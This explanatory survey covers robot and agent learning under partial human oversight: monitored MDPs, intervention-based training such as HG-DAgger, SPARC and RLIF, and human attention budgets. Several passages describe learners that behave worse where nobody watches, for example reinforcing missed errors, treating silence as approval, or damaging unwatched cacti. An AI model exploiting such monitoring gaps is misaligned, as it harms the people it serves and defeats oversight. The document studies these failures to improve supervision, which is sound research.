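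Parisi and colleagues tested several learning rules on 3 × 3 grids, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and some squares carried a penalty of 10. In two of the three versions, the agent could see the reward for a step by accepting a penalty of 0.2. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero learned to cross the penalty squares without asking for monitoring, because it then counted the penalty as zero. An agent that skipped steps with unseen rewards learned to ask for monitoring all the time, because it learned only from monitored steps.

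Another agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each situation, and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. It learned the best policy in all three versions. This rule also prevents extinction. If the robot has seen +1 for shelving a cup, the average stays at 1 after it shelves 20 more cups unwatched.

With a finite number of situations and actions, an agent of this kind is certain to learn the best policy eventually if it can get from any situation to any other, it can observe every reward sooner or later, and the monitor is truthful. A truthful monitor may hide a reward but never changes it.

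Hidden rewards are a different problem from rare ones. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that an agent in a task with rare rewards sees every reward, although most are zero. In a monitored task, an agent may see many informative rewards and still fail because a few are hidden. To learn the best policy, it may first have to press a button that turns monitoring on, even though pressing it is a poor action in itself.

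Some rewards may stay hidden forever, for example if supervisors are never available in the evening. No algorithm can guarantee the best policy in that case, because the agent can't observe whether the hidden reward is high or low. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. Suppose going up leads to gold, right to a snake, and left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, the agent treats left as leading to a snake and goes up for the gold, even if the chest is there.

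An agent should give up on rewards it can never observe, but not on those that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm adds a bonus to actions whose rewards it has seldom seen. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it is a tenth as large after 100 observations as after one. If a reward is never revealed, the number of observations stays at zero, and an agent that kept a high bonus would try the action forever. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. That alone would make it avoid the hard-to-observe rewards too, so it alternates with a second procedure that looks for them.

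Earlier proofs showed only that an agent would succeed in the long run. Kazemipour and colleagues proved a bound on how much experience their algorithm needs. The bound holds even if some rewards stay hidden. The algorithm also learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen benchmark tasks.

These guarantees suit a teacher who works fixed hours better than one who gradually stops responding. In the model, the agent can see the monitor's state and knows when a reward is hidden, but it has no such signal when a person goes silent. A tired teacher may also say "good" carelessly, which changes the reward instead of hiding it.

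The model also assumes that the average reward for an action stays constant, which policy-dependent feedback violates. If a teacher praises an action ten times with a reward of 1 and later thirty times with a reward of 0.2, the running average falls to 0.4, even though the teacher is just as pleased with the action. COACH tolerates that kind of fading, but it stores no rewards to keep learning from after the teacher leaves.

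### Situations nobody judged

A running average works only for situations the agent has met before. A robot in a home can't meet every situation in advance, so it needs a model that estimates rewards in new situations from rewards in similar ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested a neural network for this purpose on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

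In one experiment, a robot that saw its rewards only in the left half of a room learned to water plants properly in both halves, because the plants looked alike on both sides. The model's error was almost the same on the two sides (a ratio of 1.004). Without assumptions about similarity, this task counts as unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out that plants on the right should stay dry.

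Then the researchers put cacti in the unwatched half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw that penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different to it. The error in the unwatched half was now more than two billion times the error in the watched half, mostly because the watched half's error was so close to zero. The robot still did real damage in the unwatched half, where nobody could check, despite its excellent record in the watched half.

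To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same observations, each from a different random start. The models tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. The cautious robot repeatedly sampled ten models and improved its policy according to the five that gave the lowest scores, or only the one that gave the lowest. They tested it in a garden where the unwatched half had several new kinds of plant.

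The ordinary robot watered one new kind of plant about four times per episode, more often than it watered familiar plants in the watched half. The cautious robots watered the new kind about a fifth as often, and they watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more than the ordinary robot did. Caution helped less with another new kind, cutting watering by 44% to 59%. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but models trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer.

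### Reward models trained on early comparisons

A reward model trained on a person's comparisons can go stale in a similar way. The model gives each stretch of behaviour a score. To predict which of two stretches the teacher will prefer, it usually compares their scores using the formula from the off-switch example, with b set to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the teacher's answers. The agent learns from these scores and can keep learning long after the teacher stops answering, so silence doesn't cause extinction. But if the teacher answered mostly in the first hour, the model learned almost entirely from comparisons between clumsy attempts.

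Suppose a robot shelves one to three cups a minute at first, and the teacher prefers the three-cup pace to the one-cup pace 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. A simple model would fit this by adding 1 point for each extra cup per minute. Later the robot reaches ten cups a minute and starts to chip them. The model still scores this pace 7 points above the three-cup pace and predicts that the teacher would prefer it 99.9% of the time.

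Nobody has asked the teacher about this behaviour, and the agent's training makes the problem worse because it pushes the robot towards whatever scores highest. In this example, the highest-scoring behaviour is the one least like anything the teacher has seen.

Early comparisons can also leave out distinctions that matter only later. At first the teacher chooses between a cup on the shelf and a cup on the floor. By the end, every cup is on the shelf and the teacher wants the handles to face the same way. If none of the comparisons involved handles, the model hasn't been trained to score aligned handles higher, so its scores don't teach the robot to align them.

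A few late answers may not be enough to keep the model up to date with the robot's behaviour. If the teacher made 900 comparisons in the first hour and 20 in the fourth, the recent ones make up about 2% of the data. Giving them more weight would help, but it would also give more influence to answers from a teacher who may be tired by then.

The cactus experiment is a close parallel, but its model learned from exact numerical rewards, while a person's comparisons are noisier and show only which of two options was better. Caution based on disagreement between models could also help here. In the cup example, however, every model that fitted a straight line to the early comparisons would be just as confident about the ten-cup pace, so disagreement would not reveal the error. To find it, the robot would need a fresh judgement of its current behaviour, which would require a little more of the teacher's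 attention.

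## Training by human intervention, where silence counts as approval

A teacher can train a robot by watching it work and taking over when something looks wrong, instead of rating its actions. If the robot carries a plate towards the wrong shelf, the teacher takes the controls, puts the plate away and hands control back. The robot then learns from the takeover. Many methods also store the steps the teacher let pass as acceptable and train the robot on them. The assumption, as in the off-switch example, is that a person who could have stopped the robot and didn't was probably content.

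This method saves the teacher effort, because they don't have to press anything while the robot does well. But they still have to watch, and the robot records any error they miss as good work.

### HG-DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, set out the basic method and tested it on driving. "HG" stands for "human-gated", meaning that a person decides who is in control. Training runs as follows:

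1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the robot learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The robot acts while the expert watches.
3. When the expert sees the robot getting into danger, they take control and steer it back to safety. The program records what the expert does in each situation.
4. The expert hands control back.
5. After several runs, the program adds the new recordings to the old ones and retrains the robot to copy them all.

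The takeovers provide examples of recovery, which the demonstrations mostly lack. An expert rarely drifts off the road, so a car trained only to copy an expert doesn't learn how to get back on, and its small errors grow.

HG-DAgger discards the steps where the robot was in control, so it doesn't store silence as approval. An error the expert misses adds nothing false to the data, but the robot gets no correction. Kelly and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tasks in which the expert can't spot danger and react quickly.

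In the experiment, a car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. It learned from 10,000 recorded actions and then from up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. A car trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times.

A tiring expert could still cause HG-DAgger to set its safety limit too high. The method trains several neural networks and measures "doubt" by how much they disagree about what to do. The limit is the average doubt at the moment of takeover, calculated from only the last quarter of the takeovers. If the expert reacts more slowly by then, doubt will probably have risen further before each takeover, which raises the average. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the limit by a fairly small factor made dangerous parts of the road count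 as safe.

### HIL-SERL and its intervention rates

A robot that only copies its teacher cannot find a better technique. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, instead uses human takeovers in reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to train robot arms on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises, while an operator takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

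A separate program assigns the reward by checking camera images to see whether the task is complete. Its accuracy is usually above 95%. If the operator misses an error and the memory card doesn't end up in its slot, the robot normally gets no reward, so the operator's silence doesn't count as approval.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, giving each method the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. They then tested each robot 100 times per task.

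| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

With HIL-SERL, the intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the operator was in control, fell to 0% during training, and individual takeovers became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the rate didn't fall steadily. Takeovers were important to the result. A robot that had 200 demonstrations but no takeovers inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard.

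Part of the fall in the intervention rate came from the training procedure, which has the operator intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. The rate therefore depends on the operator's deliberate choices as well as the robot's need for help.

Newer systems lower the human intervention rate further. In *UniIntervene* (2026), people intervened 57% less than with HIL-SERL in tests on five real tasks, and average success was 8.6% higher. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, and people can take over as a safety backstop. A low human intervention rate can then mean that the second program is intervening instead.

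### SPARC

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) lets the teacher step in before the robot acts. The robot shows what it plans to do, waits a few seconds and then does it unless the teacher chooses something else. SPARC's designers wanted to use it in settings such as therapy for autistic children, where a robot shouldn't learn by making mistakes.

In *SPARC*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues tested the idea with ten people from a robotics research group. Each person supervised a robot coach as it guided a second robot, which stood in for a child, through a sorting game. The coach displayed each proposal with a three-second countdown. Everyone spent ten minutes with a coach that learned from their choices and ten with one that made random proposals.

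| Order | Actions overridden, learning robot | Actions overridden, random robot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | 31% | 68% |
| Random robot first | 46% | 50% |

The second robot did about equally well at the game with either coach. People who started with the random coach found the learning coach much less work, rating the lightness of the workload 5.4 out of 7 compared with 3.8 for the random coach, but they overrode it almost as often. In the other group, the number of overrides changed a great deal, but the difference in workload ratings (4.6 and 3.6) could have been due to chance. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how hard supervision feels.

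The random coach also provides evidence against reading silence as approval. Its proposals were no better for one group than for the other, but newcomers allowed half of them, while people with ten minutes' practice allowed about a third. The newcomers probably intervened less because they were inexperienced.

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 40 people teach a version of Sophie, the simulated cake-baking robot. They used both SPARC and a method in which they gave Sophie rewards and hints. In the first method people tried, workload averaged 9.0 with SPARC and 12.9 with rewards and hints. SPARC users also gave fewer inputs overall, though the difference was clear in only two of the six sessions. The median SPARC lesson lasted 1.5 to 9 minutes, depending on the session, so the experiment provides little evidence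 about tired teachers.

A longer study found no fall in interventions. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), a psychology PhD student supervised a robot tutor in two English primary schools as 25 children, one at a time, played a game about food chains. The numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant, although the researchers had expected her to accept more proposals and start fewer actions as the robot learned.

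She nevertheless reported that the work became easier. Her diary suggests that the numbers didn't change because the robot made proposals too often for her to judge each one. In the third session she was cancelling everything to avoid unsuitable actions, and in the thirteenth she noted that she had been "auto-skipping" good suggestions. A rejection, like silence, can therefore result from inattention.

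### When the teacher misses an error

In the 2017 version of SPARC, an error the teacher misses can become a habit. If the teacher doesn't respond within two seconds, the robot carries out its proposed action and gives it a reward of 0.25. If the teacher picks another action, that action gets 0.5 and the rejected proposal gets nothing. The robot always proposes the action with the highest value.

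Suppose a dish robot follows these rules, with all values starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, and ignores future rewards. It proposes the wrong shelf for a plate while the teacher is at the sink. After two seconds of silence, the robot puts the plate there, and the value of that shelf rises to 0.025. This is now the highest value, so the robot proposes the same shelf for the next plate.

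After ten unwatched plates, the wrong shelf has a value of about 0.16. The teacher then starts watching again and chooses the right shelf, but this raises the right shelf's value to only 0.05, so the robot will keep proposing the wrong shelf until the teacher has corrected it four times. After a single unwatched plate, one correction would have been enough.

Senft and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC reinforces any action the teacher fails to stop because of inattention or a slow response, and that the teacher has to stay attentive throughout.

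Even a teacher who notices an error can accidentally reinforce it by rescuing the robot. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip starts to slip, so a person takes over and finishes the lift. If the learner treats the whole attempt as a success, it reinforces the bad grip. A system called TORL-VLA avoids this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions for success that follows a takeover. The HIL-SERL researchers warn against long takeovers that repeatedly complete the task for the robot, because these make the robot overestimate how well it is doing.

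Some operators stay silent on purpose. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a procedure in which the operator does nothing the first time the robot goes badly off course, to let it explore. The operator steps in earlier only after seeing the same error twice in the same place. A learner with a separate reward for finishing the task can cope with this silence, but one that treats silence as approval would learn the error.

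### Sirius and the seconds before a takeover

People take time to react, so a robot has usually been going wrong for a moment before anyone takes over. If every step without a takeover counts as approved, so does the mistake that prompted the takeover.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, addressed this in a system called Sirius. Like HG-DAgger, Sirius trains a robot to copy recorded actions, but it also keeps the robot's own uninterrupted steps. The researchers found that their operator took about two seconds to react, or 15 robot actions, so Sirius ignores the 15 steps before each takeover. It gives the takeovers themselves half of the total training weight:

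weight of a step = desired share of training ÷ share of recorded data

The recorded shares below are made up to show the calculation.

| Kind of step | Share of recorded data | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot acting without interruption | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Last 15 steps before a takeover | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Teacher in control | 6% | 50% | 8.3 |

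When the researchers treated the steps before a takeover as ordinary robot steps, the robot performed worse. The full system outperformed earlier methods on all four tasks, which included inserting gears and packing coffee pods with a real robot arm.

The 15-step window allows for a two-second reaction. If a tired operator takes four seconds, the first 15 of the 30 bad steps fall outside it, and in this example the robot copies them with a weight of 0.5. If the operator misses an error completely, every step of it gets the same weight.

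Two recent methods treat late reactions as normal. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that a person steps in once the robot's accumulated errors pass a limit, or immediately if one error is serious enough. *GAINS* (2026) assumes that people's timing is inconsistent. It estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of only an average, and explores cautiously.

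One of Sirius's storage rules might also limit the damage from inattention. When storage is full, the rule deletes the attempts with the fewest takeovers first, so attempts that nobody watched would be among the first deleted. With room for only 500 attempts, this gave results as good as or better than keeping everything. But Liu and colleagues tested the rule as a way to save memory, with an operator who monitored the robot constantly.

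### RLIF treats a takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the moment of takeover as the robot's only reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot uses reinforcement learning to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

This handles late reactions without a fixed window, because the penalty also lowers the estimated value of earlier steps. If the robot discounts future rewards by 5% per step, an action that always leads to a penalty of −1 15 steps later has a value of about −0.46. If a harmless action happened to come before one takeover, its estimated value recovers as the robot repeats it without a penalty.

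The teacher doesn't need to be good at the task, only at noticing when the robot does it badly. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, while RLIF would teach it to avoid getting so close. Real corrections are often poor. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

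In simulations, RLIF could far surpass its teacher. One simulated teacher could control a two-legged walker at only about 20% of the reference score, but it intervened when the walker's action was clearly worse. The walker reached a score of 103 with RLIF, compared with 12 with HG-DAgger. With human operators, real robots using RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success, and also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

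The timing of takeovers has to be informative. When simulated teachers stepped in at random, average scores fell from 78 to 35 on a task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, and from 104 to 67 for the walker. Luo and colleagues also found that teachers with worse judgement produced worse policies. But they assumed that a teacher using judgement catches about 95% of clear errors throughout training, so these results don't show what happens when attention fades.

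A teacher who stops watching could do serious harm, because RLIF gives every unwatched error a reward of 0, the highest it can give. If the teacher never watches the robot at the far cupboard, the robot has no reason to work carefully there. An agent in a monitored task makes the same mistake when it counts unseen penalties as zero.

### Does a falling intervention rate mean the robot has improved?

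An intervention rate mixes the robot's errors with the teacher's attention. If the teacher takes over only after real errors, then

share of actions that trigger a takeover = error rate × share of errors the teacher catches

Suppose a robot gets 20% of its actions wrong and the teacher catches 90% of those errors, so the teacher takes over on 18% of actions. An hour later, the teacher takes over on only 4%. The robot may have cut its error rate to 4.4% while the teacher stayed just as alert. Or the robot may still be wrong 20% of the time while the teacher now catches only one error in five. In the second case, a method that treats silence as approval adds the missed errors to its training data as approved actions. Real improvement also makes lapses more likely, because people watch less well when errors are rare.

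The rate can also stay level while the robot learns, as it did in the schools. After the 25 supervised sessions, Senft and colleagues let the robot tutor another 25 children on its own. These children found about as many correct links in the food chain as those with the supervised robot, and more than children whose robot gave no help during the game. The researchers caution that a random policy might have helped just as much.

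Testing the robot without its teacher is the most direct way to find out whether it has improved. The tester disables the takeover controls, or keeps them only for emergencies, and measures success independently. The Sirius and HIL-SERL papers report such tests, and *ReF-HIL* (2026), which describes a successor to HIL-SERL, also evaluates final policies without human intervention. Success during training is a poor substitute because it includes attempts that the operator rescued.

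When disabling takeovers is too dangerous, the tester can at least report a range for the robot's failure rate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that after a takeover, nobody knows how the attempt would have ended. If 3 of 100 attempts fail and another 20 end in a takeover, the robot's own failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 23%. Someone still has to check the attempts without a takeover, or failures that the operator missed will count as successes.

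A comparison system can help show whether people are intervening less in general. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), drivers intervened for 54.68% of the driving time with one system and 22.97% with another that remembered their earlier inputs. If drivers had grown reluctant to intervene, both figures should have fallen, provided that half the drivers started with each system. However, part of the gap arose because the researchers did not count speed settings that the second system had carried over from earlier drives.

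None of these tests shows whether the teacher was still watching. To check that, researchers could rerun an early version of the robot for a few attempts late in the session, in a setting where its errors are harmless, and exclude those attempts from the training data. An attentive teacher should take over about as often as when the robot was new. If the teacher lets the old version's errors pass, the learner should stop treating recent silence as approval, even if the current robot does well on its own. No published study of intervention training appears to have combined this check with a test of the robot alone.

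## Spending a limited budget of human attention

Nobody can watch a robot closely for hours, and a learner that treats silence as approval learns any mistakes its teacher misses. Some researchers therefore design robots that need a person only part of the time. An attention budget limits how many questions, minutes or interruptions such a robot may use. The robot must choose when to use this budget and what to do while nobody is watching.

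### Exploring only while someone watches

The simplest method adapts the robot's behavior to the teacher's schedule instead of changing the schedule. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues call their 2018 version attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS). Suppose a robot knows one acceptable way to put cups away and is looking for a faster one. If it experiments while the kitchen is empty, nobody can stop it from breaking glasses. With AMPS, it experiments when someone is watching and otherwise keeps to what the teacher has approved.

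The method builds on policy shaping, which turns praise minus punishment into a probability that an action is right. For each situation, the robot keeps a list of actions the teacher has seen it take and a list of "good" actions, which have received more praise than punishment. It then chooses as follows:

- If the teacher is watching, the robot picks at random between trying an action the teacher hasn't seen and taking a good one.
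- If the teacher isn't watching, the robot takes only good actions.
- If no action of the required kind is available, the robot uses ordinary policy shaping.

The first test of AMPS used a simulated robot that had to push a cup to a square at the edge of a table. The robot earned 100 points for getting the cup to the square, lost 125 if the cup fell off and 1 for any other move. A program played the teacher, responding to 90% of actions when attentive and to none when inattentive. The results table shows the reward collected over 100 attempts, measured as the area under the learning curve.

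| Teacher's attention | Policy shaping | AMPS | Advantage of AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods of ten attempts | 4,878 | 7,024 | 44% |
| Half the time | 5,441 | 6,854 | 26% |
| All the time | 6,446 | 6,832 | 6% |

AMPS scored about the same with 20 attended attempts as with 100. Policy shaping improved with more attention, so the advantage of AMPS over it shrank. The AMPS score may have stayed flat because the robot experiments while someone watches, and it loses points when it experiments.

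The evidence from people is much weaker. Fourteen volunteers taught a real robot arm the same task, each using one of the two methods, and the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. The others gave feedback for ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, returned for four and left the robot alone for one. Over these 20 attempts, AMPS averaged −127 and policy shaping −181. The p-value was 0.787, meaning that if the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 79% of the time.

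The researchers then continued each robot's training in simulation. AMPS finished 14% ahead, but this difference could also have been due to chance (p = 0.085). With so few participants, and only six unattended attempts each, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

The researchers also scheduled the periods of attention in advance, so the robot didn't have to detect them. A robot in a home would sometimes misjudge whether someone was watching. If it classifies an absent person as watching, it will experiment unsupervised, which AMPS is meant to prevent. Overlooking someone who is watching only wastes a chance to learn.

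### Asking for attention

With AMPS the teacher still decides when to look, and may be at the sink when the robot handles its first plate. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with Active AMPS, in which the robot asks for attention. It does so only if both of these conditions hold:

- No action in the current situation has at least δ more praises than punishments.
- At least t actions have passed since the last request.

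The researchers set δ to 1, so the robot stops asking about a situation after a single net approval. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the first condition, which would make the robot ask when it already has an approved action. But the text gives the rule as stated here, and the robot did ask less often as approvals accumulated.

In simulation, a robot using Active AMPS sorted four cups by colour into two boxes and could ask about at most one action in three. In AMPS Interval, the version used for comparison, the teacher looked at every third action. Over 100 attempts, the teacher watched an average of 18.7 actions with Active AMPS and 184.7 with AMPS Interval. Active AMPS used 89.9% less feedback, yet the area under its learning curve was 11.0% larger. Some of that gain may come from Active AMPS experimenting less, because AMPS Interval tries unseen actions whenever the teacher looks,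 even if it already has an approved one.

Twelve people then taught a real robot while copying out lists of words at a desk that faced away from it. They decided when to walk over with AMPS, while the robot called them with the other two methods. This time the robot sensed attention with an overhead camera that detected the red jacket each participant wore. The robot took twelve actions with each method.

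| Method | Actions that received feedback | Words copied | Annoyance (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | 5.83 | 76.75 | 1.83 |
| AMPS Interval | 4.00 | 120.17 | 1.50 |
| Active AMPS | 3.00 | 136.25 | 1.33 |

People copied 77.5% more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS and gave 48.5% less feedback. Most of the increase in copying came from letting the robot call for attention. With AMPS Interval, where the robot called on a fixed schedule, people copied 57% more words than with AMPS. Timing the calls according to the robot's knowledge, as Active AMPS does, raised the word count a further 13% over AMPS Interval. The differences in annoyance could have been due to chance.

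The robots learned about equally well with all three methods, but twelve actions are too few to show much difference. Each robot also began with 47 actions of earlier training. The researchers chose that point because Active AMPS had begun to ask less often by then, which suited the comparison of workloads but favoured their method.

### The cost of an interruption

A question that takes a second to answer can still disrupt the teacher's concentration for several minutes. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite research showing that frequent interruptions make people worse at complex tasks, and that interrupting a complex task does more harm than interrupting a simple one.

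Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include this cost in a formula for the burden of taking control of a robot:

burden = number of interventions × (switching time + actions per intervention)

Suppose a robot needs 50 corrective actions, and switching to the robot and back takes the teacher as long as 20 actions. Splitting the corrections into ten interventions of five actions takes the time of 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 actions, while splitting them into two interventions of 25 takes the time of 2 × (20 + 25) = 90.

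In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks the person to take over when a situation is novel or risky, whereas in HG-DAgger the person decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by how much several neural networks disagree about what to do, much as HG-DAgger measures doubt. It measures risk as 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the current situation.

The robot needs both measures because familiar situations can be difficult. It may have put plates between glasses many times, so its networks predict similar actions, but a small slip will still break something. A robot that measured only novelty wouldn't ask for help there.

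The user sets the budget as a share of time steps, such as 1%. The robot sets each threshold so that the same share of the situations it has visited exceeds that threshold. It takes control back only when its own choice would be close to the teacher's and the risk is below the median, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure from ThriftyDAgger lowered its successes to 49. However, the robot asked for more help than a user might expect from a 1% budget. Each measure has its own threshold, so novelty triggered a takeover on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, nearly 2% in total.

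ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per training attempt, compared with 1.49 interventions and 20.3 actions for HG-DAgger. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch takes longer than about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, and a teacher using HG-DAgger has to watch constantly.

In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching memory game between the robots' requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, participants helped the robots complete 9.2 tasks on average and found 33.0 pairs of cards. With the next-best method in which the robots asked for help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and participants found 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, participants had to give up the card game to watch all three robots, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

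### Sharing a few people among many robots

With a large fleet, several robots may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. Once someone starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

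The proposed version sends human help first to robots that have broken down or become stuck, then to uncertain ones, and then to those likely to fail soon. Early in training, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because rescuing a robot only gets it moving again, while taking control of a working one produces examples that improve the policy shared by the whole fleet.

The researchers score each method by its return on human effort:

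return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total time spent helping)

With 100 simulated robots, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Return here measures reward per unit of human help, not the total work done, so a fleet can score well while performing poorly. For example, a fleet that earned 40% less reward with 90% less help would raise its return about sixfold. In the model, everyone also helps equally well at all times, so it can't show whether a busy supervisor should rest.

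### Advice budgets

Researchers can most easily compare ways of using a fixed budget when a program plays the teacher. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used trained programs to advise beginners in Pac-Man and Mountain Car. Each teacher could name the right action only 1,000 times in Pac-Man, which is about half the moves in one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car.

The simplest teachers advised on every move until the budget ran out. Others saved their advice for important situations, measured by

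importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

If the best move in Pac-Man is worth 300 points and the worst is worth 50, the importance is the difference, 250. If they are worth 210 and 200, the importance is only 10, and advice would make little difference. A third group also waited until the student was about to make a mistake, which the teacher knew either because the student announced its next move or because the teacher predicted it.

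Correcting mistakes in important situations generally worked best, but the best timing depended on the student. Pac-Man students with a simple view of the game, who could reach only about 2,600 points, gained a lot from early advice, and their best teachers used most of the budget in the first ten games. Students with a better view, who could reach about 3,800 points, got no significant benefit from early advice, and the best teachers of the same type spread their advice over 20 to 100 games.

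Early advice can still be a good default. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it works very well for neural-network learners when the advice budget is small, because good early examples make the rest of learning more stable. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats teaching as its own decision problem, in which the teacher considers how much advice it has left.

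Torrey and Taylor limited how often the teacher could give advice, but not how long it watched. A teacher waiting for an important mistake has to follow every move, which is little work for a program but the tiring part for a person. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which a person teaching a robot only once couldn't do.

In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues also counted how long the teacher had to watch the student. In their Pac-Man experiments, students averaged 3,056 points after 200 games when the teacher watched for important mistakes, against 2,688 for the next-best strategy. But that teacher had to keep watching for about 90 games, while one that corrected every mistake from the start used up its budget after ten games.

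In one study, the student decided when to ask for the teacher's attention, and the teacher decided whether the situation called for advice. Once the teacher had given advice, it kept watching until the student no longer needed any, which avoided switching back and forth. This took less attention than constant watching, and students learned about as much.

Amir and colleagues measure attention by the number of situations the teacher has to assess and by how long the teaching lasts. The number matters more in a self-driving car, where the person is present anyway but may not be watching the road, while the duration matters more when an expert has come to a laboratory to train a robot.

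### Six questions for 900 dishes

The timing of questions affects how much a limited number of them can help. Suppose a robot has to put away 900 dishes and may ask the teacher six questions. Each answer settles where one kind of dish belongs.

The first 400 dishes are of eight kinds. The robot is unsure about four of them and guesses right half the time. It is sure about the other four, but wrong about one of them. Two new kinds, both of which it is unsure about, appear among the last 500 dishes. Each original kind comes up 100 times in all, and each new kind 50 times.

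The robot could ask about the first six kinds of dish it meets, start each block of 150 dishes by asking about a kind it hasn't asked about yet, or ask only about kinds it is unsure of. The table gives the average number of dishes it would misplace with each strategy.

| When the robot asks | Misplaced dishes |
|---|---|
| Never | 350 |
| At regular intervals | About 222 |
| As early as possible | 125 |
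| When unsure | 100 |

Questions asked at regular intervals do badly because most of the answers come after the robot has already misplaced many dishes. They also interrupt the teacher six times. The early questions would all come within about the first ten dishes, so the teacher could answer them in one visit.

Asking early fails when the task changes. The robot that asks early has no questions left when two new kinds of dish appear, so it guesses where they go and misplaces 50 of them. A robot that asks when unsure still has two questions left for the new kinds. If the new kinds never appeared, those two questions would go unused, and the robot that asks early would make only 75 errors.

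The ranking also assumes that late answers are as accurate as early ones. If fatigue makes 30% of the teacher's answers wrong in the second half, a question about a new kind leaves 15 dishes misplaced on average. Guessing would leave 25, so the question prevents only 10 errors instead of the 25 that a reliable answer would prevent.

### Errors the robot is sure about

The robot that asks when unsure makes all 100 of its errors on one kind of dish that it is wrongly sure about. Allowing it more questions wouldn't help, because it has already asked about everything it was unsure of. If it instead used two extra questions at the start to check two randomly chosen kinds out of the four it was sure about, it would have a 50% chance of finding the mistake, and its average number of errors would fall to 50.

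Active AMPS can classify a wrong action as good after a single mistake by the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, a wrong action has a 10% chance of being praised. Being praised once puts the action on the good list and stops the questions. If it is the only action on the list, the robot will repeat it whenever the teacher isn't watching, even if the coded reward favours another. Setting δ to 2 would cut the risk to about 1% if the teacher's mistakes were independent, but the robot would need at least two answers for every situation. This setting would do little to protect against a teacher who habitually pressed "good".

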